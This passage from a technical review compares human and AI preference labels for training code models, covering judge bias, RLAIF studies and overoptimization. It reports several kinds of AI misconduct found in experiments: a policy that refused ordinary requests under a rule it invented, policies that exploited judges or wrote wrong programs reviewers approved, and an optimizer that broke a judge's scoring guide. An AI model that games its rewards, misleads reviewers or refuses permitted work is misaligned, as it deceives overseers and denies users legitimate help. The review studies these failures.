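These students imitated whole answers, which is not how RLAIF usually works. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on human-written data, then had each large model label pairs of responses and trained the student on those labels with DPO. The score was only 5.2%. The difference is plausible because a label only marks which of two texts is better, while an imitated answer also supplies the teacher's wording and layout. Methods such as Critic-Evol, in which a large model writes the preferred program,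 may fall between the two.

Leakage was greater for programming and writing than for mathematics. It can also hide the harm done by other biases. When the same model labels the training data and evaluates the trained policy, the policy scores well for having learned that model's preferences. The evaluation therefore needs tests, human reviewers or an unrelated judge model.

The judges identified their students' answers about as well as by guessing, so they did not seem to favour their students by recognising them. A small classifier could tell three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers carried traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Replacing individual words and phrases reduced it less.

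### Panels, other families and corrections

A labelling model from another family can't favour its own drafts, because the data contains none. It still has other biases, and other families may share them. In Soumik's test, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta all preferred Markdown. Li and colleagues found almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama, but their score compares two judges with each other, so it would also be close to zero if both had the same bias.

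A panel of judges reduces independent errors but not biases that all the judges share. If three judges each make random, independent errors on 30% of pairs, their majority is wrong on only 21.6%. If all three make the same mistakes because they favour code with comments, the majority is still wrong on 30%. Soumik cites some studies in which diverse panels were more reliable and one in which adding perspectives amplified certain biases. A panel is most useful when its members have different biases, so a project has to measure the judges' biases before choosing the panel.

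Measuring a bias also makes it possible to correct for it. Li and colleagues tested several corrections on human-labelled pairs in which GPT-4 judged answers from models related to it. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. This difference was 17.8 points without any correction, 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

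A project could do something similar for comments by adding harmless comments to one program in each of a few hundred pairs and measuring how far the labels move. If the comments raise a program's score by 1.0, as in the opening example, subtracting 1.0 changes program A's lead of 0.4 to a deficit of 0.6 and lowers its soft label from 0.60 to 0.35. This correction works only for biases that somebody has thought to measure and that have a similar effect everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for Markdown ranged from 0 on creative writing to +1.00 on mathematics, so a single correction for formatting would be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

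## What happened when models were trained on each kind of label

In the best-known comparison of AI and human labels, Lee and colleagues trained policies on each kind of label for summaries and dialogue, not code, and people liked the results about equally. Most experiments on code have used only one kind of label, and in some of them a language model both labelled the training data and graded the result.

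### The direct comparison

Lee and colleagues started with response pairs that people had already labelled. OpenAI's dataset had about 92,000 pairs of summaries, and Anthropic's two datasets, one for helpful dialogue and one for harmless dialogue, had more than 40,000 pairs each. Google's PaLM 2 Large then labelled the same pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The two copies therefore differed mainly in whether people or PaLM 2 Large had labelled the pairs.

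People ranked the policies' responses to new prompts, along with those of the supervised baseline that both policies started from:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF beats baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF beats baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF beats RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

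Before correction, none of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, people judged each response separately and rated 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

The correction matters because both policies learned to write longer summaries, averaging 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the chance of winning from the ratio of the two lengths:

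$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\frac{\text{length of } A}{\text{length of } B}\right)$$

The corrected win rate is the prediction for equal lengths, σ(*a* + *b*). On summaries, the correction reduces RLAIF's lead over an even split from 21 points to 9, so length could explain more than half of the apparent gain. The correction may be too large, since longer summaries can be better by including more of the original post. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither policy improved meaningfully on the baseline after the correction.

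The policies tied even though the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human preferences. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human labels 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. The corresponding rates were 67.8% and 76.0% for helpful dialogue, and 69.7% and 72.1% for harmless dialogue.

Part of the explanation is that the test favours human labels. The held-out labels come from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model can score well by learning those labellers' tastes, which the people who judged the final policies may not have shared. Accuracy also counts random and systematic errors equally, although random errors do much less harm in training. Finally, the held-out pairs differ from the responses a policy writes late in training.

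Another result suggests that reward-model accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality. Lee and colleagues made two sets of AI labels for summaries, one with a basic prompt and the other with detailed instructions and a request for reasoning. The basic prompt's labels produced the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the policy trained using the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. They trained only one policy with each set of labels, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed.

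The tie may also mean that the test is not very sensitive to label quality. PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs of summaries, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. Yet the policy trained with Extra-Small's labels beat the baseline 68% of the time, and 59% after the length correction, the same corrected figure as with PaLM 2 Large's labels. If such different labellers produce similar policies, a tie between human and AI labels is weak evidence that the labels are equally good. A language model also helped choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate, so AI judgement influenced both sides of the comparison.

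These results are even less informative about code. People disagree about which of two acceptable summaries is better, but Program A, the version of `chunk` that loses the last group, is wrong even if many people like it.

### AI labels for code

Dutta and colleagues used their eight-question checklist to train GPT-2-large, which has 780 million parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, 23.4% of its scripts ran successfully, and training on GPT-3.5's answers to the checklist raised this to 27.9%. The rate for Gorilla, a 7-billion-parameter model, was 26.9%. In one example, the fine-tuned model and Gorilla both used an undefined variable, while the model trained on AI feedback defined its variable first.

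The researchers measured success by running the scripts, so this improvement does not depend on an AI judge's opinion. But a script can run without doing what the user asked. A separate measure of whether the script called the right function rose only from 73.0% to 73.6%, which suggests training mainly removed errors that stop a script from running. The comparison with Gorilla is less impressive than the difference in size implies, because Gorilla's developers focused on generating the function call, not the complete script.

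In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) used AI labels for qualities that tests cannot easily measure. They assigned each of 10,000 programming instructions to one of five preferences: following instructions, explaining the code, efficiency, readability and coding style. For each instruction, four models chosen at random from a pool of 14 wrote responses, and GPT-3.5 rated them from 1 to 5 on the assigned preference. The highest- and lowest-rated responses became a preference pair.

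The researchers set aside 500 instructions for evaluation and used the rest to train CodeLlama-7B-Instruct with DPO. They tried DPO both on its own and after supervised fine-tuning on about 96,000 answers written by GPT-4. Two judges graded the results from 1 to 10, using GPT-4's answers as a reference. The table also shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt in HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems with tests:

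| Training | GPT-3.5's grade | GPT-4's grade | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 | 33.2% |
| Supervised | 5.83 | 5.84 | 45.6% |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 | 35.8% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 36.7% |

Adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning raised the grade by 1.25 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but by only 0.01 when the judge was GPT-4, the stronger model. The policy had clearly learned to produce responses that get high grades from GPT-3.5. Weyssow and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may simply give higher grades to a different style.

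The two judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, disagree on how the final model compares with the one that had only supervised fine-tuning. Two of the researchers rated 100 responses, and GPT-3.5 generally agreed with them more closely than GPT-4 did. But all 100 responses came from the final model, so the ratings can't show whether people preferred it to the other model, or which judge was right.

In tests of correctness, the final model solved more problems than the original, as Weyssow and colleagues report, but the gain came from supervised fine-tuning. Adding DPO removed 8.9 of the 12.4 points that fine-tuning had gained. GPT-3.5's labels contained little information about whether a program worked, because the researchers had told it to rate other qualities. Even when they asked it to judge correctness in a separate check, GPT-3.5 gave similar ratings to programs that passed the tests and programs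 that failed them, while GPT-4 gave clearly higher ratings to those that passed.

### Better liked, but no more useful

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter chatbot at Tencent on ChatGPT's labels for general prompts, such as open questions, mathematics and reading tasks. During this training, which they call basic RLAIF, the share of HumanEval problems the chatbot solved fell to nearly zero. HumanEval is the original version of HumanEval+ and has fewer tests.

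The collapse came from text the model added around its code. The prompt asked it to complete a function without adding an explanation, and before RLAIF it returned only code. After RLAIF, it introduced the code with a phrase such as "Here is a possible implementation" and described the function at the end. Python cannot run a file containing ordinary sentences, so the answer failed whether or not the code was correct. The collapse shows that the model had become worse at following instructions, but it is not evidence that its programs had become worse.

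The same problem may account for much of the chatbot's wider decline. Its average score on four benchmarks fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, and a drop of about 30 points on HumanEval alone would cause nearly all of that.

The explanations did not lower reviewers' satisfaction with the answers to coding prompts, which was 45% both before and after RLAIF. When reviewers compared the two versions, the new one won 62.5% of the time. Each category had only 20 prompts, so 45% is nine answers, and the preference could be due to chance. The pattern is still plausible, because an explanation can make an answer more pleasant to read without making the program work.

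Over all 12 categories, the new model won 58.1% of comparisons with the old one, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% (151 of 240) to 58.3% (140 of 240), and to 54.6% with more training. Li and colleagues examined individual cases and found that the new model won mostly where the old answer was already satisfactory, by adding detail or improving the layout. In other cases, the extra detail introduced mistakes.

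The researchers traced the problem to the labels. ChatGPT's labels agreed with human checks on 78% of pairs for open questions, but only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple choice. In a second experiment, they checked answers to mathematics and multiple-choice prompts against known solutions before labelling them, which raised label accuracy to at least 80% for both. Satisfaction after training was 65.0%, slightly above the starting level. HumanEval scores also stayed stable for longer, even though the researchers labelled code the same way as before.

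### Copying the labelling model

Developers who have a strong model to label answers could instead have it write answers and train the policy to imitate them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues compared the two approaches on general instructions in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). They noticed that many projects used answers from GPT-3.5 for supervised fine-tuning and labels from the stronger GPT-4 for the next stage. An improvement in that next stage might therefore come from switching to a better model rather than from the use of preference labels.

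Sharma and colleagues compared AI feedback with fine-tuning alone on several base models, using the same set of prompts. For AI feedback, they fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's preference labels for the other 90%. This usually beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, often by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did at least as well as AI feedback for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

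Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 possible responses. The weak student's responses centre on the 40th percentile of quality and the strong teacher's on the 80th. Labels on pairs of the student's responses teach it to choose the better of its own attempts, but few of those attempts are as good as the teacher's. Imitating the teacher gives the student better responses directly. Labels become more useful when the student already produces some excellent responses and needs to learn which they are.

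The evaluation is weakened because the model that supplied the labels or answers also graded the policies. Sharma and colleagues expected this to favour AI feedback, since training and grading used the same preferences. The later experiments on preference leakage suggest the opposite, since judges favoured students that had imitated the judges' answers much more than students trained on the judges' labels. GPT-4 may therefore have overrated the models trained to imitate its answers.

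CodeUltraFeedback fits the explanation from Sharma and colleagues well. The answers used for supervised fine-tuning came from GPT-4 and the labels came from the weaker GPT-3.5, so the labels could add little, and training on them barely raised GPT-4's grades. GPT-4 might have favoured a model that had learned from its answers, but supervised fine-tuning also raised the HumanEval+ score by 12.4 points, which does not depend on any judge.

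The checklist experiment does not include this comparison, because Dutta and colleagues did not fine-tune their model on scripts written by GPT-3.5. Training on such scripts might not have worked, since Gorilla's developers had found that even GPT-4, without fine-tuning, was worse than their model at choosing the right function for a request. But a labelling model can notice an undefined variable even when it does not know the right function.

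Imitation also requires a better model to imitate, and a company training the strongest model in its field doesn't have one. Lee and colleagues showed that labels can help even without a better model. In their direct RLAIF experiment on helpful dialogue, the policy started from the same model that provided the labels, and people preferred the trained policy to that model 66% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human labels. Writing an excellent answer takes a person much more effort than recognising one, so human preferences can be better than human examples. For a language model, comparing two long answers can cost more than writing one, because the model has to process both.

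### Designers' feedback on interface code

Cursor's models show that human feedback can improve a code model in practice. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment at Apple. It involved 21 professional designers and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which wrote the code for web pages from short descriptions.

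The designers gave feedback on screenshots in four ways. They chose the better of two pages, wrote comments on a page, marked areas of a page and attached comments to them ("sketching"), or revised the page themselves in design software. For comments and sketches, a language model changed the code as the designer had asked, and the changed page became the preferred response. Six researchers then looked at a sample of the pairs without knowing which page was supposed to be better:

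| Feedback | Pages or pairs covered | Researchers agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% |
| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% |

Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each method, or about 3.7 hours per method across all designers. Choosing between two pages produced by far the most labels, but the researchers agreed with those choices no more often than chance. One reason is that the researchers had already removed the worst pages, so the designers often had to choose between two pages with different flaws.

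Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback to score screenshots against their descriptions. The code model wrote about 400,000 pages, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the code model to prefer the best page for each description over a random one. In blind comparisons, people preferred the models trained on sketches and on revisions to both the original model and the one trained on simple choices. Sketches worked best overall, although they covered about a sixth as many items as the choices. In a second experiment, the researchers applied the sketch-based reward to other code models, and the best of these beat GPT-5.

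In this experiment, Wu and colleagues also trained the code model solely on automatic scores from a version of UIClip trained without human preferences. UIClip, which was also the starting point for the reward models, had learned to score web pages partly from examples with deliberately added flaws. Training on its scores improved the code model, mainly by helping it avoid obvious faults such as overlapping text, but the best designer feedback produced better pages.

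The comparison is close to a test of human against AI labels, but UIClip is a small scoring model rather than a language model that can reason about a design. The designers' labels also supplemented UIClip's, because every reward model started from UIClip and continued to learn from pairs that UIClip had labelled. The experiment therefore measures what a few hours of expert feedback add to an automatic score.

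The evaluation was also small. The same six researchers made 405 comparisons among six models, or about 27 for each pair, which gives a margin of error of around 19 percentage points for any one pair. They judged only screenshots, so the results don't show whether the code was easy to maintain or whether the buttons worked.

An earlier project by some of the same researchers suggests why designers were useful. *UICoder* (Wu, Schoop and colleagues) trained a model to write interface code using feedback from compilers, which check that code is valid, and from models that can read images. According to the designer study, this improved the model's syntax, but it still made many design mistakes. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has since made automated feedback more elaborate, using several AI agents to assess whether visual code runs and how it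 looks.

Feedback can also measure whether a response helps with the next task. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to comment on proposed code changes. In one version, a comment earned a higher reward if a second model could use it to produce an edit close to the one the programmer had made. This rewards specific advice over a vague complaint that the code is "not well-written".

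### Testing the two kinds of label on code

Dutta, Weyssow, Li and their colleagues trained models on AI labels without a matching set of human labels, and the designers' feedback was compared with an automatic scorer. To compare human and AI labels directly, researchers would need to train code models on each kind, as Lee and colleagues did for summaries.

One code model would write two programs for each of, say, 10,000 prompts. Three developers and a current language model would label the same pairs, using the same instructions. The researchers would then train one policy on the developers' labels and another on the model's, with the same reward-model architecture, learning algorithm and amount of training. They would train a third policy to imitate programs the labelling model wrote for those prompts, to check whether training on its labels works better than copying its programs. Each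 version would need several training runs, because one run can turn out better by luck.

Grading should not depend on either set of labellers. Hidden tests could measure correctness, and programmers who had not labelled the training data could compare the programs without knowing which policy wrote them. With 2,000 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. The researchers would need to extract the code from each reply before running it, check whether the preferred programs were longer or had more comments, and report correctness and readability separately.

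The human labels would cost about $234,000 and the AI labels about $300 at the late-2026 prices estimated earlier. The AI-trained policy would probably do better on short functions, where current models seem to judge correctness more accurately than generalist developers. The result for readability is much harder to predict, because the developers who label the training data may disagree with the programmers who grade the final policies.

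## How training exploits errors in the labels

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on programs produced before any model has been trained to earn that judge's approval. Training then makes approved programs more common, including wrong ones that the judge approves by mistake.

Suppose that on difficult prompts 10% of a policy's programs are correct, 85% are obviously wrong and 5% are wrong but plausible, like program A. A judge accepts 95% of the correct programs, 2% of the obviously wrong ones and 90% of the plausible ones, so about 93% of its verdicts are right. The policy then trains with a reward of 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one. With β at 0.1, the best policy makes accepted programs about 22,000 times more likely relative to rejected ones, so it writes almost nothing else. The share of accepted programs that are correct is

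$$\frac{0.10\times 0.95}{0.10\times 0.95 + 0.85\times 0.02 + 0.05\times 0.90} \approx 0.61$$

The judge is the same as before, but only 61% of its verdicts are now right, while the average reward is close to the maximum of 1. Training has still raised the share of correct programs from 10% to 61%. With more training, quality can start to fall, because the policy can learn kinds of plausible wrong program that were rare or absent at the start.

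### The overoptimization curve

Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher reward still means better results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it on general instructions with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

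The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score continued to rise. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where *d* measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point, π_init. The constant *a* describes how much the policy gains as it moves away, and *b* how quickly the reward model's errors eat into that gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the policy is no better than when it started.

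Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so their policies could move further before quality fell. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping training earlier.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, selecting for a higher proxy score still raises the true score, on average by half as much as the proxy score. A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy's responses become less like the labelled ones. A learned preference for comments can become such an error, because the policy keeps adding them long after they stop being useful.

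This is why an outdated reward model is a problem, and why developers retrain reward models on fresh responses. If *k* rounds of retraining divide the same total distance equally, the formula predicts an extra gain of

$$b\,d\log k$$

Two rounds add 0.69*bd* and four add 1.39*bd*, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The prediction depends on *a* and *b* staying constant between rounds, and it must eventually fail as the rounds get shorter.

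In this experiment, the gold model's verdicts were correct by definition, so the curve shows only the gap between the reward model and its labeller. New labels from the same source can narrow that gap, but they can't correct the labeller's own errors, which the curve leaves out.

DPO has no separate reward model but has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline.

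### Programs that reviewers wrongly approve

Human reviewers miss faults too, and a policy can learn to produce the faults they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with DeepSeek-Coder-7B on contest-style programming problems, which had an average of 34 tests each. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence.

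The researchers did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. For `chunk`, these might be an empty list and a list of four items with a group size of two. Program A passes both, so it gets the same reward as program B.

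| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness improved little. The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares their failures on the same problems. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. The error rate increased for nine of the ten reviewers, although with so few people the increase was only just statistically significant.

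Wen and colleagues also found that the original model's wrong programs usually failed the reviewer's first test, often because of an obvious error such as reading past the end of a list. After training, some wrong programs passed all of a reviewer's three to five tests, including one that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so reviewers found them harder to follow and relied more on testing.

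The main limitation is that the reward was a stand-in for human judgement, not a model trained on real labels. It was, in effect, execution feedback with too few tests. Still, its correlation with the reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two reviewers and above the 0.49 between a reviewer and the full set of tests. A reward model trained on real labels would also learn people's preferences for comments or clear names, which might have made the code more readable instead of less.

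The same paper's reading comprehension experiments address part of this objection, because their reward models learned from real human judgements. Reviewers' approval of wrong answers in these experiments rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

In a comparison run, the researchers rewarded only programs that passed all the tests. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong programs rose much less than it had with two tests. The policy therefore became misleading largely because the two-test reward didn't penalize faults that the reviewers also missed, rather than because of reinforcement learning itself.

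### Code policies and AI judges

Few experiments have trained a code policy against an AI judge and then checked the result independently. Fetanat (2026) came close in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average. The judge was either a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model or the 7-billion-parameter model itself.

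The study measured success by Pass@32, the share of problems for which a judge accepts at least one of 32 answers. The untrained model already scored above 95% with both judges, which left little room for improvement, and scores rose by only 0.24 to 1.43 points after training. Fetanat found that the study's test runner had passed programs without running some of their tests, and withheld the test results. It is therefore unclear whether the policies improved, stayed the same or got worse.

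A follow-up study, *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), shows that a judge's score can stay high even when most of a model's programs cannot run. When Fetanat generated new answers with two of the trained models, 63% and 67% of the programs were not valid Python, mostly because of an extra closing bracket, compared with 0.4% for both models in the original run. For the model trained against the 72B judge, Pass@32 as scored by that judge fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. The judge accepted 61% of this model's invalid programs.

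The damage is not evidence of reward hacking. The other damaged model had trained on test results instead of a judge's verdicts, and the cause may have been a fault in how the saved models were stored or loaded. But the judge's leniency still matters for training, where each answer is scored separately, because a program that cannot run would have a good chance of earning a reward. Pass@32 also hides the problem because it requires only one accepted answer out of 32. With a single attempt, the same judge scored the original model at 84% and the damaged one at 68%.

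Stronger evidence of exploitation comes from work on general instructions. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies against the small judges. When the judges answered without reasoning, every policy eventually got high scores from its own judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

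One policy trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring learned a trick that earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Because of such scores, reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem until the researchers read the responses. The policy refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that prohibited them, and added a note praising its own refusal. This still worked on gpt-oss-120b after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

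The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did not indicate that policies would exploit them. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had an alpha of 0.86, and a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge had 0.88. Policies exploited both judges, but gpt-oss-120b detected this only in the policies trained against the non-reasoning judge.

### How quickly a policy finds an error

A policy can exploit an error only if it sometimes produces the kind of response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step the "exposure" of an error:

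$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here *N* is the number of responses per step, *p* is the share that contain the pattern and *f* is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step.

The researchers trained policies on mathematics problems against judges that sometimes accepted a lone "{" or "Thought process:" as a correct answer. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. The first pattern to take hold had typically been rewarded a few hundred times by then. At three rewards per step, that would take roughly 80 to 270 steps, or fewer as the pattern becomes more common.

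These absurd answers are rare in practice, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policies to produce them more often. A policy without this fine-tuning exploited nothing in 300 steps. Code models already make plausible mistakes like program A's, so ordinary bugs could appear much more often during training. However, the experiment did not cover code, and a correct program competes more directly with a plausible wrong one than a correct answer does with "{".

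Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most answers in a group are right, one more accepted answer gets little extra reinforcement. On a hard problem, the exploit may be the only accepted answer, and training then reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. A judge that was 97.9% accurate was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, compared with one of three runs for a judge that was 93.3% accurate. In all four runs where the researchers blocked one exploit pattern by rule, the policy learned another.

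Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings, and usually spread quickly from there. It did not appear in the other two. It started earlier when good answers already tended to have the favoured feature, because training on the real task made that feature more common. A judge that favours comments may therefore be exploited early, since good programs often have them.

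### Prompts that exploit a judge

Developers can run into the same problem without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt and keeps the version with the best score. In a legal-review task, a judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The rewritten prompt led the model to fill every explanation with terms the judge favoured, and the share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system had become no better at finding defects.

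Wahi also tuned a judge's prompt to match human scores for code quality. The judge gave exactly the same score as the experts 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15, the judge matched only about 41% of the scores for the other 39.

Part of this drop may come from the labels, because experts scored only the 15 directories and a language model calibrated to those experts scored the rest. The 80% score is also imprecise, since it represents 12 matches out of 15 and has a margin of error of about 20 points. The result still resembles overoptimization, because the judge appears to have been tuned too closely to a small set of labels.

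In an earlier version of the system, a change that broke the judge lowered its measured error. The rewriting model replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing usable scores. The software then gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. This happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt.

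### Noticing the failure and paying for new labels

People often quickly spot faults that an AI judge has missed, such as a refusal to answer or a program with too many brackets. The faults in Wen and colleagues' experiment are harder to notice because human reviewers had already missed them. A developer who spot-checks a few programs has the same weaknesses as those reviewers. An automatic detector that examines a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on these programs.

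The published experiments do not show that policies exploit human labels more slowly than AI labels. In both cases the policy usually trains against an automatic judge and can test its weaknesses thousands of times an hour. Wen and colleagues do not report when their policy became misleading. Against AI judges, exploitation often began within a few hundred steps, and many ordinary training runs last longer than that.

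*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one way to detect exploitation during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same responses, and a growing gap between their scores is a warning. The refusals that Liu, Yu and colleagues found would have passed this check if the second judge had been gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1, so a person also has to read the responses. For code, checking that programs are valid Python takes almost no compute and would have caught Fetanat's damaged models immediately.

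At the late-2026 prices estimated earlier, labeling four rounds of 10,000 new pairs would cost about $936,000 with three developers per pair and $1,200 with a model judge. But the judge's labels help only if the reward model is out of date. If the policy is exploiting the judge's own errors, the judge will repeat them on the new pairs. Direct RLAIF has this weakness throughout training. New human labels have the same limitation when reviewers again get ten minutes and write two or three simple tests.

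A small sample is enough to check for obvious exploitation. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) rewarded models for code that scored well on an automatic quality analyser, then asked people to compare programs from models trained with and without this reward. The reviewers preferred the program from the rewarded model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, so that model had probably learned more than how to satisfy the analyser. At $60 an hour and 7.8 minutes per comparison, such a check costs about $1,240. At the same rate, having an expert spend an hour on each of 159 programs, looking for faults like those Wen and colleagues' reviewers missed, would cost about $9,500.

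Test results on a small sample can also correct an AI judge's estimate of how good a policy is. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), GPT-4o mini predicted whether short Python programs would pass their tests. Adding real test results for 5% of the programs cut the error in its estimates by 18%, and adding them for 10% cut it by 32%. The correction failed when GPT-4o mini had also written the programs. A correction fitted to one model's programs may not work for another's, so keeping a judge calibrated requires testing new samples as the policy changes.

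## What tests can settle and what they leave to judgement

A test that gives `chunk` five items and a group size of two fails program A every time, no matter how clear the comments are or how long the policy has trained. No human or AI labeller is that consistent, so developers rely mainly on execution feedback, where they can get it, to judge functional correctness (whether a program does what the task requires when it runs). But good tests are expensive to build, sometimes give wrong results, and leave out much of what programmers want from code.

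### From test results to an update

The policy writes several programs for the same prompt, and the training software runs each one against the tests and turns the results into rewards. GRPO, the algorithm Fetanat used, then compares each program with the rest of its group:

$$a_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here *R_i* is the reward for program *i*, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. As in REINFORCE, training makes programs with a positive *a_i* more likely and those with a negative *a_i* less likely. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), comparing programs within the group reduces the need for a separate network that predicts scores.

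Suppose the policy writes eight versions of `chunk`, and there are four tests: an empty list, four items in groups of two, five items in groups of two, and two items with a group size of five. Program A passes the first two tests and program B passes all four. The reward can be all-or-nothing, with 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, or it can be the share of tests passed:

| Programs in the group | Tests passed | *a*, all-or-nothing | *a*, partial credit |
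|---|---|---|---|
| Two like program B | 4 of 4 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Four like program A | 2 of 4 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Two that crash | 0 of 4 | −0.58 | −1.41 |

Partial credit helps when no program passes every test, because all-or-nothing rewards would then be identical and the policy would learn nothing. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it for attempts that make progress without breaking other code. But it can also reinforce a bug. If the group had six programs like A and two that crash, A would get +0.58 and become more common.

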